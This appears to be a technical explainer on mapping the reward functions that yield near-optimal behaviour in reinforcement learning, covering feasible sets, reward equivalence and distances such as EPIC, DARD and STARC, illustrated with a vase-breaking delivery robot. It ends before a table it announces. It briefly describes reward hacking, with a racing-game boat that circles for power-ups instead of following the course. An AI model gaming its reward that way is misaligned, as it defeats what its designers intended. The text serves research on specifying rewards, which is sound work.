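# Mapping the reward functions that lead to near-optimal behaviour, and how sensitive behaviour is to the choice among them

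## Reward functions, policies and the set to be mapped

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each action in each situation. To train a robot to deliver parcels, for example, a designer writes a reward function or fits one to human judgements, and a training algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour to make the total reward as high as possible.

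A reward function rarely states exactly what the designer wants, and sometimes the gap does serious harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. But many inexact reward functions are harmless. If the parcel robot receives a reward of 11 for a delivery instead of the correct 10, it will very likely drive the same route. So a large set of reward functions leads to behaviour that is optimal or nearly optimal by the designer's intended standard. Mapping that set means finding which reward functions belong to it, where its boundaries lie, and how behaviour changes when a reward function crosses one.

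Operations researchers worked on a version of this problem long before deep learning. In 1986, White and Eldeib studied sequential decision problems whose parameters the decision-maker knows only imprecisely. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked in the opposite direction with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. This is difficult because infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

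### States, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives after $t$ steps has weight $\gamma^t$ in the total, so later rewards count for less.

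A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. It may be deterministic or it may roll dice. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A policy is optimal for $R$ if no other policy has a higher return under $R$. Several policies can tie, so write $\text{Opt}(R)$ for the whole set of them. The relation that takes each reward function to its optimal policies is the reward-to-policy map. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best:

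$$\text{Reg}_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi).$$

Regret is defined only relative to a reward function, so the same policy can have zero regret under one reward function and high regret under another. The two reward functions that matter most are the training reward, which the agent is trained on, and the intended reward, which represents what the designer wants and is the standard for judging everything else.

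One more quantity makes the subject tractable. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s,\, a_t=a).$$

Take the formula for the return, write the expectation at each time step as a sum over state-action pairs, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. The result is

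$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, d^\pi(s,a) = \langle R, d^\pi\rangle,$$

the inner product of reward and occupancy. The environment and the policy affect the return only through $d^\pi$, and the designer's choice enters only through $R$. Each policy becomes a fixed point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, each reward function becomes a direction in that space, and the optimal policy is the point that lies furthest in that direction. Return is therefore linear in reward: double every number in $R$ and every return doubles, average two reward functions and the returns average too. As Skalse and colleagues note, the entries of $d^\pi$ always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.9, every policy has the same budget of ten discounted visits, and policies differ only in how they spend it.

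### A delivery robot with three plans

A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A robot at a starting point has a parcel to deliver and three plans to choose from. It can take a two-move shortcut that breaks a vase on the first move, take a four-move detour that breaks nothing, or stay where it is forever. The robot gets a reward of 10 on the last move of a delivery, loses $w$ when it breaks the vase, and loses $c$ on each move. The discount factor is 0.9. After a delivery, the robot stays in a final state and gets no further reward.

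On the shortcut the robot pays $w + c$ at once and collects $10 - c$ one step later, which counts at 0.9. The return is

$$-w - c + 0.9\,(10 - c) = 9 - w - 1.9c.$$

The detour takes four moves, with discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which sum to 3.439. Each move subtracts $c$ before discounting, and the delivery reward of 10 comes with the fourth move, at weight 0.729. The return is therefore $7.29 - 3.439c$, compared with 0 for staying put.

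Suppose the designer thinks that a vase is worth half a delivery and that each move should carry only a small penalty. The intended reward then has $w = 5$ and $c = 0.5$.

| Plan | Deliveries (discounted) | Breakages (discounted) | Moves (discounted) | Return | Return under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | $9 - w - 1.9c$ | 3.05 |
| Detour | 0.729 | 0 | 3.439 | $7.29 - 3.439c$ | 5.57 |
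| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour is optimal, the shortcut has a regret of 2.52, and staying put has a regret of 5.57. The three middle columns condense each policy's occupancy measure by adding up the visits on which the same thing happens. A policy's return is the sum of these three columns weighted by 10, $-w$ and $-c$, respectively.

Suppose the designer gets the training reward wrong by setting $w = 3$, with the right $c$. The shortcut then earns 5.05 and the detour still earns 5.57, so the robot spares the vase and the mistake does no harm. With $w = 2$, the shortcut earns 6.05, so the robot breaks the vase and does 2.52 worse than the detour under the reward the designer intended. The training log would not reveal the mistake, because 6.05 is more than the detour could have earned. If instead the designer gets $w$ right but sets $c = 3$, the shortcut earns $-1.7$ and the detour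 $-3.03$, so the robot never leaves the starting point.

### The set to be mapped, and its neighbours

The near-optimal reward set contains all reward functions whose optimal policies have regret of at most a chosen tolerance under the intended reward. Write $R^*$ for the intended reward, $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance and $\mathcal{R}$ for the family of reward functions under consideration. Then

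$$\mathcal{N}_\varepsilon(R^*) = \{R \in \mathcal{R} : \text{Reg}_{R^*}(\pi) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \pi \in \text{Opt}(R)\}.$$

Testing a candidate reward function $R$ means optimising under $R$ to find what the agent would do, then scoring the outcome under $R^*$. With a tolerance of 1, the robot's near-optimal reward set contains $w=3$, $c=0.5$ but excludes $w=2$, $c=0.5$, which has a regret of 2.52. With a tolerance of 3, the set contains both.

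This set differs from the set of near-optimal policies under one fixed reward, $\Pi_\varepsilon(R^*)$, which contains policies rather than reward functions. For example, suppose a robot tosses a biased coin at the start and takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise. Its regret under the intended reward is $2.52p$, so with a tolerance of 1, every such robot with $p$ up to about 0.40 is near-optimal. $\Pi_\varepsilon(R^*)$ includes the policies of these robots but does not identify which training rewards would produce them.

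The feasible reward set turns the question round and holds the policy still. It contains all reward functions under which one given policy is optimal:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \{R \in \mathcal{R} : \pi \in \text{Opt}(R)\}.$$

The idea of a feasible set comes from inverse reinforcement learning. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) credits its formulation to Metelli and colleagues (2021), who proposed recovering every reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour instead of searching for the one true reward function behind it. An onlooker who sees the robot take the detour can't tell whether the vase is worth 5 or 500, because both values belong to the detour's feasible set. The definition doesn't require the policy to be good, so the shortcut has a feasible set too.

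The three sets fit together. A reward function belongs to $\mathcal{N}_\varepsilon(R^*)$ exactly when $\text{Opt}(R)$ lies inside $\Pi_\varepsilon(R^*)$. If one asks only that some optimal policy be near-optimal, the resulting set is the union of the feasible sets of all near-optimal policies:

$$\bigcup_{\pi \in \Pi_\varepsilon(R^*)} \mathcal{F}(\pi).$$

This suggests listing the policies that are good enough by the intended reward, then finding the reward functions that lead to each. In the robot example, the detour is the only one of the three plans that is good enough for any tolerance below 2.52, so the near-optimal reward set is the detour's feasible set without the ties.

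### Compatibility by degrees

A reward function is either in the feasible set or outside it, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that this binary distinction discards useful information. In their example, an expert offered a muffin, a cake and a soup eats the muffin. Two candidate reward functions both assign 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, but the first assigns 0.99 to the muffin and the second assigns it 0. Both fall outside the feasible set because neither makes the muffin optimal, but the first is clearly the better account of the expert's choice.

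Their remedy is to measure how far a reward function is from making the expert's policy $\pi^E$ optimal:

$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(R) = \max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi^E).$$

(Non)compatibility is the expert's regret under the candidate reward, so a larger value means a worse fit. The two candidates score 0.01 and 1, and the feasible set consists of the reward functions that score exactly 0. Accepting every reward function that scores at most some threshold $\Delta > 0$ enlarges this set to include rewards under which the expert is only near-optimal. If the expert is known to make mistakes, and its regret under the true reward lies between $L$ and $U$, the score becomes the distance from its regret under the candidate reward to that interval.

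The motive for the change is partly statistical. Learning the feasible set from demonstrations requires at least as many samples of the expert's behaviour as there are states, which Lazzati and colleagues prove with a simple example. The expert makes one decision, in one of many states, between two actions. The first action earns a reward of $\theta$ in every state, and the second always earns 0. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only $\theta = 0$ is feasible, because a positive $\theta$ makes that choice a mistake and a negative $\theta$ makes all the others mistakes. A learner that hasn't observed that state can't tell which of the two sets is right. Graded compatibility mostly avoids this problem. With $S$ equally likely states, a single deviation changes the score of a positive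 $\theta$ from 0 to $\theta/S$, which is negligible when there are a million states.

Their algorithm therefore takes one reward function at a time instead of outputting a set. It estimates the expert's return from the demonstrations and the best possible return from its own exploration, then compares the difference with a threshold. When transitions and rewards are linear in a known list of features, the number of samples it needs provably grows with the length of the list and does not depend on the number of states. In the conference paper that introduced the framework, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) describe the linearity assumption as too strong for most real applications and leave experiments for later.

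Compatibility scores the expert's policy under the candidate reward, but mapping the near-optimal reward set requires scoring the candidate's optimal policy under the intended reward. In a version of the 2024 paper's meal example, the expert's true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and $-1$ for the soup. One candidate assigns them 0.99, 1 and $-1$, and another assigns 0.99, $-1$ and 1. Both have a (non)compatibility of 0.01, because each puts the muffin 0.01 below the best option. But an agent that optimises the first candidate eats the cake and loses 0.01 by the true reward, while an agent that optimises the second eats the soup and loses 2. Lazzati and colleagues regard the equal scores as correct, and they are for their purpose, because the expert's choice of the muffin doesn't reveal how bad the soup is. The difference does matter to a designer who is about to train an agent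 on one of the candidates.

In the robot example, candidate rewards with very different (non)compatibility can lead to the same behaviour. If the demonstrated policy is the detour, the candidate $w = 2$, $c = 0.5$ has a (non)compatibility of 0.48, while the candidate $w = -50$, $c = 0.5$, which heavily rewards breaking the vase, has one of 52.48. Both make the robot take the shortcut, with a regret of 2.52 under the intended reward. The score also depends on scale. Dividing every number in the $w = 2$ candidate by 100, including the delivery reward, lowers its (non)compatibility to 0.0048, but the robot still breaks the vase.

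### What the mapper has to decide

The definition of the near-optimal reward set leaves several choices open, and different choices can produce very different maps of the same problem.

The word "every" is one such choice. Under the all-zero reward function, all policies earn zero reward, so all of them are optimal, including the good ones. If only some optimal policy had to be near-optimal, this function would belong to the near-optimal reward set of every problem, even though a robot trained on it might deliver the parcel, smash the vase or sit still. Requiring every optimal policy to be near-optimal excludes it, unless the tolerance is so generous that all policies qualify.

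The feasible reward set uses the weaker reading, so it always contains the all-zero reward function and sometimes contains nothing else. Knowing that the set is non-empty can therefore be completely uninformative. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, when rewards must be linear in a list of features, the set contains only the all-zero reward function if, at every stage, no hyperplane separates the features of the actions the expert takes from those of the actions the expert avoids.

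At $w = 2.4795$, $c = 0.5$, there is an ordinary tie. The shortcut and the detour both earn 5.57, and the robot could learn either. Such ties fill only a line in the plane of all pairs $(w, c)$, so the choice between "every" and "some" hardly changes the size of the map. Near-ties matter more. At $w = 2.6$ the detour beats the shortcut by 0.12, and a training run that stops a little short of the optimum could end with either. Skalse and colleagues do not assume that training finds an optimal policy, on the grounds that deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and often gets stuck. A cautious mapper can allow for this by requiring that every policy within some $\delta$ of the best under the training reward have regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under the intended one.

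The tolerance is measured in units of intended return, so multiplying the intended reward by ten multiplies every regret by ten and makes the old tolerance ten times as strict. It helps to state the tolerance as a share of a reference value, such as the best plan's return. The shortcut's regret of 2.52 is about 45 per cent of that return. In a finite problem, the set grows in jumps as the tolerance rises. For any training reward, at least one of the worst optimal policies is deterministic, so the set can change only when the tolerance passes the regret of some deterministic policy. For the robot, the jumps come at 2.52 and 5.57, so tolerances of 0.1 and 2.5 give the same map.

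Skalse and colleagues measure regret from the start. The traditional definition of an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates, is stricter and requires the shortfall to be at most $\varepsilon$ from every state. Suppose the robot could also halt halfway along the shortcut, and its policy is to take the detour but halt if it is ever at that halfway point. This policy has no regret from the start, because it never reaches the halfway point, but from there it forgoes 9.5. Which measure is right depends on whether someone might move the robot to a state it would not otherwise reach.

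The most general choice for the family of reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ is a full table, with a free number for every state and action. With a full table, any policy is optimal for some reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove this by assigning 0 to every action the policy might take and $-1$ to every other action, so that the policy's return is 0, the highest possible. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it in states it never visits. Many tables also share the same optimal policies, because potential shaping (adding the discounted value of a function at the next state minus its value at the current state) changes the table but not the optimal policies.

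A handful of weights is far easier to survey, and the robot's family has just two, $w$ and $c$, but such a family can't produce every behaviour. For example, a fourth plan might be a longer detour of six moves that also spares the vase. Its return is $5.90 - 4.69c$, which is below the four-move detour's for every $c$ of zero or more. No sensible pair of weights makes the robot take it, though a full table easily could. If $c$ is fixed at 0.5, the robot never stays put either, because the four-move detour earns 5.57 whatever the value of $w$. A map over few weights may therefore look reassuring only because the family excludes the bad behaviour. It also can't show the effect of uncertainty about something the weights don't express, such as whether the vase's owner minds the noise.

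### When the standard is a list of acceptable policies

The standard so far has been an intended reward, but a designer may not have one. She may instead have a target policy for the agent to reproduce. The set to map is then the feasible set, excluding rewards under which another policy is also optimal. Or she may have an unranked list of acceptable policies.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) which wishes of this last kind a reward function can express. In their setup, a designer has a set of acceptable deterministic policies in mind and must find a Markov reward function that singles out that set for a learner. They define "singles out" in two ways. In the strict version, all acceptable policies are exactly optimal and all others do worse. In the looser version, each acceptable policy need only be within some $\varepsilon$ of the optimum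 and beat every unacceptable one.

For some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function works. A simple example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so any combination is optimal, including the two policies that take the same action everywhere, which Alice wanted to exclude. Loosening the requirement so that the acceptable policies only have to outperform the others doesn't always help. If the actions don't affect which state comes next, each policy's return is the sum of one term for its choice in the first state and another for its choice in the second. The returns of the two acceptable policies then add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable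 ones. Another example, from Abel and colleagues, is a grid world in which Alice would like Bob to keep moving in one direction and doesn't mind which.

In other cases, a reward function can meet the looser requirement but not the strict one. If three of the four policies are acceptable, all except the one that takes the second action in both states, the strict requirement fails for the same reason as before. But a reward function that gives the second action a lower reward than the first in each state meets the looser requirement, because it ranks the unacceptable policy last.

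These failures occurred in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tested. For each setting of their small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward function could express each one. The share that could be expressed was clearly higher under the looser requirement, and it fell as the acceptable policies became more unlike one another. They caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. To check a set, they compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and of each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. They then use a linear program to find a reward function, if one exists, that makes the acceptable policies equally good and puts the others below them by as wide a gap as possible. The check runs in polynomial time.

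The impossibility result is less serious than it sounds for a designer who only needs the agent to end up doing something acceptable. She can pick one policy from her list and use the one-line construction of Skalse and colleagues to make that policy optimal and its rivals not. This fails only for lists that distinguish between policies by what they do in states they never reach, because no return from the start can reflect those differences. The result is a problem when she wants the reward function to convey her whole list, so that Bob can choose any policy on it but no others. It also shows that a list of acceptable policies is a more general standard than an intended reward with a tolerance. The deterministic policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best under some $R^*$ always satisfy the looser requirement, since $R^*$ itself singles them out, so a list that fails that requirement can't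 come from any intended reward.

Under any of these standards, the map applies to only one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately while no single reward function expresses it in all of them. The robot example shows a milder form of this dependence on the environment. Suppose someone blocks the four-move detour and leaves only the six-move one. Under the intended reward, the detour now earns 3.56 and the shortcut still earns 3.05, so the designer would still rather keep the vase. But the training reward $w = 3$, which was harmless before, gives the shortcut 5.05 and the longer detour 3.56, so the robot now breaks the vase. For any tolerance below 0.51, this unchanged reward function is no longer in the near-optimal set.

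## Grouping reward functions that ask for the same behaviour

Many reward functions have the same optimal policies, so the first step in mapping them is to group those that do. The functions in some groups share optimal policies in any environment, while those in other groups do so only in a particular environment.

### Changes that leave the optimal plan alone

The simplest harmless change is positive scaling, which multiplies every return by the same positive number.

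Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. The designer picks a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, for every state, and replaces the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The reward can now depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. These terms cancel except for the first subtraction, so every policy's return falls by the potential of the starting state.

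Suppose the robot's designer wants to reward progress, so she sets the potential to 2 at the start, to 6 halfway along the shortcut, to 3, 5 and 7 at the detour's three intermediate points, and to 0 after delivery.

| Plan | Extra reward on each move | Discounted total | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3.4, −6 | −2 | 3.05 | 1.05 |
| Detour | 0.7, 1.5, 1.3, −7 | −2 | 5.57 | 3.57 |
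| Stay | −0.2 at every step, forever | −2 | 0 | −2 |

If she gave the robot the 3.4 for reaching the halfway point without the later deductions, it would earn 6.45 by taking the shortcut, so it would break the vase.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping only if the agent collects the constant forever. Suppose the robot gets an extra 1 at every step until it delivers the parcel and nothing afterwards. This adds 1.9 to the shortcut, 3.44 to the detour and 10 to staying put. Staying put now earns 10 and the detour earns 9.01, so the robot never leaves.

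A third change matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the vase stands to one side of the shortcut, and the robot breaks it on one crossing in five. One reward function subtracts 5 for each broken vase, and another subtracts 1 for every crossing. Both subtract 1 per crossing on average, so they give every policy the same expected return. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this $S'$-redistribution, which is any change to the rewards for different next states that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. It includes any change to the reward for transitions that can't happen.

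Skalse and Abate proved that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes (scaling, shaping and redistribution) turns one into the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adopts this result.

An agent that finds the optimum doesn't need the whole ordering. With $w = 5$ the shortcut earns 3.05 and beats staying put, while with $w = 50$ it earns $-41.95$ and loses to staying put. The orderings differ, but the detour wins both times. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out exactly which changes preserve the set of optimal policies. Pick any function $\Psi$ of the state to be the new optimal value, meaning the best return available from that state onwards. The new reward $R_2$ must then satisfy

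$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal before. Every formerly optimal action is then worth $\Psi(s)$ and every other action is worth less, by any amount the designer likes. These optimality-preserving changes include the other three as special cases and form much larger groups.

The groups also show whether a source of data is good enough to learn a reward function from. No amount of data can separate reward functions that would have produced the same data, but this does no harm if they all have the same optimal policies. In a fixed environment, this is true of most of the sources that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study. A surprising exception is a judge who ranks trajectories and never makes a mistake. Suppose the robot breaks the vase on 40 per cent of crossings. The three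 plans have four possible outcomes, and the judge ranks them in the same order, from best to worst, with either $w = 5$ or $w = 8$: shortcut with the vase intact, detour, shortcut with the vase broken, staying put. But the shortcut's expected return is 6.05 with $w = 5$ and 4.85 with $w = 8$, so it beats the detour's 5.57 only with $w = 5$. A judge who makes more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value can be more informative, because the error rate reveals the size of the gap. This requires unlimited data and errors that follow a known formula.

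### What survives a change of environment

Positive scaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policies under any transition function and any starting distribution. They are the only changes guaranteed to do so when nothing is known about the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) credits this result to the 1999 paper on shaping. The discount factor has to stay the same, however. For example, at a discount factor of 0.99, the extra rewards in the table above would reduce the return from the shortcut by 2.54 and the return from staying put by 20.

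A change to the reward function that preserves optimal behaviour in one environment may not preserve it when the environment changes. For example, the penalties $w = 3$ and $w = 5$ lead to the same plan while the four-move detour is open, but to different plans once it is blocked.

Redistribution can fail much more badly. If someone moves the vase from the side of the shortcut to the middle, every crossing breaks it. The reward function that subtracts 5 for a broken vase now gives the shortcut a return of 3.05, so the robot takes the detour. The one that subtracts 1 for every crossing still gives the shortcut 7.05, so the robot breaks the vase every time. A third reward function could add 100 for a broken vase and subtract 26.25 for an intact one. When one crossing in five broke the vase, its expected penalty per crossing was also 1, so every policy had the same expected return under all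 three functions before the move.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any reward function and any two environments with different transitions, redistributing reward in the first environment can produce any expected reward in the second for the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. This works because two different probability distributions over next states are linearly independent, so one can fix the average reward under the first and still choose the average under the second freely. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, because rewards that depend only on the state and action cannot be redistributed among next states.

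### From groups to distances

Merging equivalent reward functions still leaves infinitely many groups, so it would help to know which groups are close to each other. Numerical distance is a poor guide. At $c = 0.5$, the robot takes the shortcut when the penalty is 2.47 and the detour when it is 2.49, because the boundary is near 2.48. It also takes the detour when the penalty is 50, which is much further from 2.49. Multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far from the original but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

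The first distance designed to avoid these problems without training a policy was EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard, or canonical, form. Let $\mu(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and landing in a random next state, with the two drawn independently, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of $\mu$ over random states. The canonical form is

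$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\mu(s') - \mu(s) - \gamma\bar\mu.$$

The extra terms cancel any shaping. Shaping $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ whose average is $\bar\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. It adds $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ and $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ to the other three, so the total change is zero.

The second step is to compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions and convert it to the Pearson distance:

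$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores positive scaling, so reward functions that differ only by scaling and shaping have a distance of 0. The maximum distance is 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises $R_B$ instead of $R_A$, its regret under $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ measures how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. The bound guarantees that regret goes to 0 as the distance does, and it also applies in unseen environments if the distribution covers the transitions there. But the bound is numerically weak. In a 3×3 grid with five actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that $K$ is at most 405. With a discount of 0.99, the factor multiplying $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ and the distance could reach 648,000.

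The experiments are more encouraging. PointMaze is a simulated task in which a point mass has to get round a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions for it in four ways and trained new policies on each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
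| True reward | 0 | −5.99 | −6.05 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.042 | −6.99 | −6.51 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.051 | −6.62 | −7.02 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states only | 0.488 | −28.5 | −11.7 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states and actions | 0.548 | −6.91 | −28.5 |

The last row gives the strongest reason to measure the reward function itself. A designer who looked only at the trained policy in the original maze would have accepted this reward function, although it is further from the true reward than any of the others. But the distances form two clumps, near 0.05 and near 0.5, so the experiment can't show how well EPIC ranks reward functions in between.

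### The trouble with impossible transitions

EPIC draws the next state without regard to the current one, so it may need the reward for a transition that can't happen, such as a jump from one side of a wall to the other. A neural network trained to predict rewards has never seen such a transition, and its output there may be meaningless. Wulfe and colleagues designed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to deal with this. It keeps the Pearson distance but replaces the canonical form with

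$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\nu(s') - \nu(s) - \gamma\kappa(s,s').$$

Here $\nu(s)$ is the average reward for a random action in $s$, with the next state drawn from a model of the environment. The last term, $\kappa(s,s')$, is the average reward for going from a successor of $s$ to a successor of $s'$ by a random action, with both successors drawn from the model. Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on learned reward functions in two simulated domains, multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, and report that it predicted policy performance significantly better than the baselines. They don't prove a regret bound.

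In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) criticise both distances as ad hoc. They argue that the distances cover only some of the relevant transformations and have "serious pathologies in some settings". All three also co-wrote *STARC*, which gives the details.

Neither distance removes redistribution. The two reward functions that subtract 5 per broken vase and 1 per crossing give every policy the same return, but their EPIC distance isn't 0. Two reward functions can also have a small EPIC distance and still disagree seriously. Suppose both assign the same huge numbers to impossible transitions and small, opposite numbers to possible ones. The huge numbers dominate the correlation, so the distance is close to 0, yet one function's best policy is the other's worst. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, but only because $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$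 is huge as well. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue that regret should instead be compared with the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and they prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret measured this way.

DARD can still depend on rewards for impossible transitions, because its last term uses the reward for going from a successor of $s$ to a successor of $s'$, and that transition may be impossible. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give an example with three states in a cycle, where both available actions move the agent to the next state. Two reward functions are 0 on every possible transition, but on impossible ones the first rewards one action and the second rewards the other. All policies are equally good under both functions, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. Applying DARD's conversion twice can also give a different result from applying it once, even though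 the conversion is meant to produce a standard form.

Whether EPIC's treatment of redistribution is a fault depends on what the distance is used for. The two vase rewards are equivalent while the vase stands to one side, but they lead to different plans once it stands in the middle. A designer who expects the environment to change should therefore want a distance that distinguishes between them.

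### STARC

STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances for a given environment. A canonicalisation function $c$ removes both shaping and redistribution. Dividing by a norm $n$ (a measure of size) then removes scale, and a metric $m$ measures what is left:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, the division is skipped. One suitable canonicalisation uses any fixed policy $\pi$ and its value $V^\pi(s)$, the return it would collect from $s$ onwards under $R$:

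$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\right].$$

For the robot, let $\pi$ be the policy of staying at the start. The canonical reward is zero everywhere except at the start, where its values for the three actions are the returns of the three plans. The canonical form of the intended reward is therefore $(3.05,\ 5.57,\ 0)$ at the start, and dividing by its Euclidean length of 6.35 gives $(0.48,\ 0.88,\ 0)$.

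Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Suppose $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under $R_2$. Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ can then cost at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ doesn't depend on the reward functions. The proof rests on the fact that two standardised rewards that are close together give every policy nearly the same return, so if a switch doesn't lose under one, it can't lose much under the other. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, which some pair of policies always reaches. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and the distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same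 order.

To test how well different distances track regret, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They measured regret between optimal policies only. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the canonicalisation above and the same norms. Switching to the sum of absolute values as the norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while one choice of norms lowered EPIC's to 0.052. Because these reward functions were generated rather than learned, the test doesn't cover the errors on unfamiliar transitions that DARD was designed to avoid.

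Distance estimates in continuous environments are much rougher. In Reacher, a simulated arm that has to reach a target, a shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward function with a second target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact negative of the true reward. The order is as expected, which is enough for ranking candidates. But because even a shaped copy of the true reward gets an estimate of 0.90, nobody could use these estimates with the regret bound to certify a reward function.

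### Plotting many reward functions at once

If you know the distance between every pair of reward functions, you can plot them all in one picture. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, do this with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a plane so that the distances between them match the given ones as closely as possible. For each of three simulated flying tasks (joining a formation, chasing another aircraft and approaching a runway), they learned 30 reward functions from comparisons of trajectories, ten with neural networks and ten with each of two versions of a decision tree. They measured similarity by how closely two functions agreed in ranking a common set of 200 trajectories, and added the true reward to the plot.

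In the formation task, the neural networks formed a tight cluster near the true reward. In the landing task, the regions covered by the three methods overlapped, and in the chase task they were more distinct. Policies trained on reward functions further from the true one tended to be worse, but not consistently. Bewley and colleagues suggest filling in such plots by varying the learning algorithm's settings, which could map the space of learnable reward functions and how it relates to policy performance. They also suggest plotting the same reward function at several points during learning to see whether it stabilises.

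A two-dimensional plot necessarily distorts most problems. With 32 states and 4 actions, 96 dimensions remain after canonicalisation, and multidimensional scaling reduces them to two. Points that look close may be far apart in directions the plot doesn't show. The method also displays only the reward functions someone has already learned or chosen, so an area may be empty only because nobody looked there.

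### Grouping by distance or by behaviour

The alternative is to group reward functions by the behaviour they produce. This means solving for the optimal policy under each one if the problem is small, or training policies on sampled reward functions and clustering the results if it is large. The robot example shows how much the two groupings can differ. The table uses the STARC distance from above (maximum 2) to compare training rewards that have the right $c$ but the wrong vase penalty.

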